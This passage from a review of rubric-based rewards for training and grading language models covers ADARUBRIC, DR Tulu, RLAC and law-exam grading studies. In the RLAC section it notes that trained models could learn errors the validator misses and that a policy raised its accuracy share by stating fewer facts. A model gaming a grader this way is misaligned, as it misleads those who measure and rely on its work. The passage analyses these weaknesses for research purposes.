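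Rubric rewards also worked for agents. After GLM 4.6 was trained on tasks in CoreCraft, a simulated company, its pass rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its pass rate also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with unfamiliar tools and its own grading method.

None of these experiments shows what the expert writing or the flip test contributed. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a policy on generated rubrics for the same prompts, or on criteria that hadn't been through the flip test. The instruction-following results also come from only one training run.

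### One rubric for a whole type of task

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, and even generated ones become expensive if every task needs its own. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a model write one rubric for each type of task and reuses it. Each rubric has about five dimensions, with five described levels for each. For software repair, the dimensions are understanding the issue, navigating the repository, writing correct code, covering it with tests and keeping the change small.

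The judge scores every step of the agent's record from 1 to 5 on each dimension and states how relevant the step is to that dimension. A weighted average combines the step scores. A filter then rejects any record that falls below a minimum on even one dimension, since an agent that searches well but reasons badly can still have a good average.

Ding compared the scores with human ratings on three sets of agent tasks. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4 judging without a rubric. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, Ding also tested simpler versions:

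| Rubric | Correlation with humans | Success of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same general dimensions for everything | 0.51 | 19.1% |
| A fixed template for the domain | 0.65 | 22.4% |
| Generated, without relevance weights | 0.72 | 24.0% |
| Full method | 0.79 | 27.8% |

Replacing general dimensions with a fixed template raised the correlation by 0.14, and replacing the template with a generated rubric raised it by another 0.07. A developer with only a few kinds of task could therefore get much of the benefit by writing the templates by hand.

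Ding claims that reusing rubrics makes evaluation more than 95% cheaper. This can hardly be true of the total cost, because reuse saves only the one call that writes the rubric, and a 20-step record judged on five dimensions still needs 100 scores. The formula for combining the steps also looks wrong, though this may be a misprint. It multiplies each score by its relevance but doesn't include relevance in the denominator, so an irrelevant step pulls the average down. If one step scores 5 with a relevance of 1 and another scores 3 with a relevance of 0.1, the formula gives 2.65, while a proper weighted average gives 4.8.

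A shared rubric also can't contain the facts of a particular task. A criterion like "correct code" leaves the judge to work out what the correct change would be. Instance-specific rubrics are meant to remove this vagueness.

### Criteria that change with the policy

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, instead uses rubrics that are specific to each question, draw on search results and change during training. Searching first lets the generator write criteria about facts that it doesn't know, such as a guideline that came out last month. Changing the rubric lets it cover behavior that nobody foresaw. If reports on blood thinners begin to cite a withdrawn guideline, for example, a later version can penalize that. This approach requires extra searching, and its rewards are hard to compare over time because a score of 0.7 may mean something different after the rubric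 has changed. Ding suggests combining the two approaches by using a reusable rubric as the starting point for one that changes.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes changing criteria further by replacing the list with a critic, a second model that reads each response and names the one thing most likely to be wrong with it. An external validator checks only that. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets the reward; otherwise the policy does. The critic and the policy both keep training.

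Let R(c) be 1 if a response meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. The response meets all its criteria exactly when the smallest R(c) is 1. If a critic always finds an unmet criterion when there is one, only the criterion it picks needs to be checked, and the reward depends on one verdict instead of 20 or 40. But if the critic picks a criterion the response meets and overlooks one it doesn't, the response is rewarded as if it met them all.

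Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, with a validator that compares claims with Wikipedia. These are the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was about as accurate as the other method and used less than a fifth as many checks. The validator used in training also supplied the test scores, so models trained with either method could have learned to make errors that the validator misses. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, a 4-billion-parameter policy ended slightly worse than before training.

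They also froze the critic to test whether it needs to keep learning. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than the critic that kept learning (82.5% against 81.7%). But the policy had learned to state fewer facts, and the average biography had 17.8 correct ones instead of 21.6. This supports updating the criteria as the policy changes. It also shows why accuracy should be measured together with how much a response contains.

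On programming tasks, where the critic proposes a test case, RLAC averaged 53.2% and 56.6% for two versions of a model, compared with 52.3% and 55.9% for ordinary training on unit tests. The gains are small, but RLAC ran 97.5% fewer tests.

A ten-page report is much longer than eight sentences or a short program. The critic would have to find the worst fault in tens of thousands of tokens, and no Wikipedia article could confirm a fault such as "misjudges which drug is safest".

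### Criteria that need professional judgment

Law exams show how hard it can be to write down what experts look for. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading them. In one study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German exam answers on an 18-point scale. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average. In another study, a point scheme reduced the spread between graders from 5.3 points to 2.9.

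Rubrics usually help language-model judges on long and complex tasks too. When GPT-5 received the grading scheme and a sample solution for public-law exams, its agreement with instructors rose from 0.58 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the same material made GPT-5.1 less accurate, and the public-law sample had only 16 answers.

An answer can score well on average and still contain a fatal error. In a Polish study, a language-model judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental legal errors. A gate might have caught these errors, but only if someone had listed them in advance, and Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors should be fatal.

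Legal questions can also have more than one defensible answer. Suppose question A is worth four points and step B, which arises only if the answer to A is yes, is worth six. A student who argues well that the answer to A is no never reaches B. Scoring this 4 out of 10 punishes a valid answer, while scoring it 4 out of 4 gives full marks for less work. If the student is wrong about A, examiners may not deduct points again for later steps that follow logically from the mistake. An ordinary list of met and unmet criteria handles neither case, and Nagl found no automatic legal grader that had been tested on them.

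Lawyers sometimes judge better without a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, one of the studies in the review, attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. The test suited overall comparison because the differences between the levels were artificial and affected every aspect of an answer at once, and nobody had tested the rubrics beforehand. Still, the gap suggests that a rubric can miss what an expert sees immediately. In *RubricBench*, too, judges with human-written rubrics scored at most about 85%. Nagl still prefers rubrics for exams, because a student can challenge a criterion but not an overall impression.

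### What a program can still check

Long tasks leave a detailed record, so programs can check more than the final text. One coding criterion in RuVerBench required the agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini, as the judge, passed a record in which the agent created a file and then edited it without reading it. A few lines of code could check the order of the calls in the log. Programs can also run the tests, confirm that each tool call has valid arguments, and compare the final state of a database with the intended one.

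For research reports, *DR Tulu* instructs the model to mark each factual claim with the identifiers of the search results that support it, and never to invent an identifier. A program can confirm that every identifier belongs to a result the search returned, but this check doesn't show whether the result supports the claim, whether the source is good, or whether the report leaves out a better one.

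Checking quotations has the same limit. Nagl proposes that a judge quote the passage that earns each credit and that a program confirm the passage exists, which would catch invented evidence. But the quotation would still match if a student stated a rule only to reject it, and if an argument is missing, the judge has nothing to quote.

A program can also grade a single step of a longer task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite search queries. A program checks how high passages containing the known answer rank in the results, and a judge grades the query against a rubric based on experts' explanations. The combined reward differed between responses in 44% of GRPO groups, compared with 6.5% for a yes/no check of whether the answer appeared in the top three results.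 However, the program needs an answer key, and finding the right page is only the first step in producing a research report.
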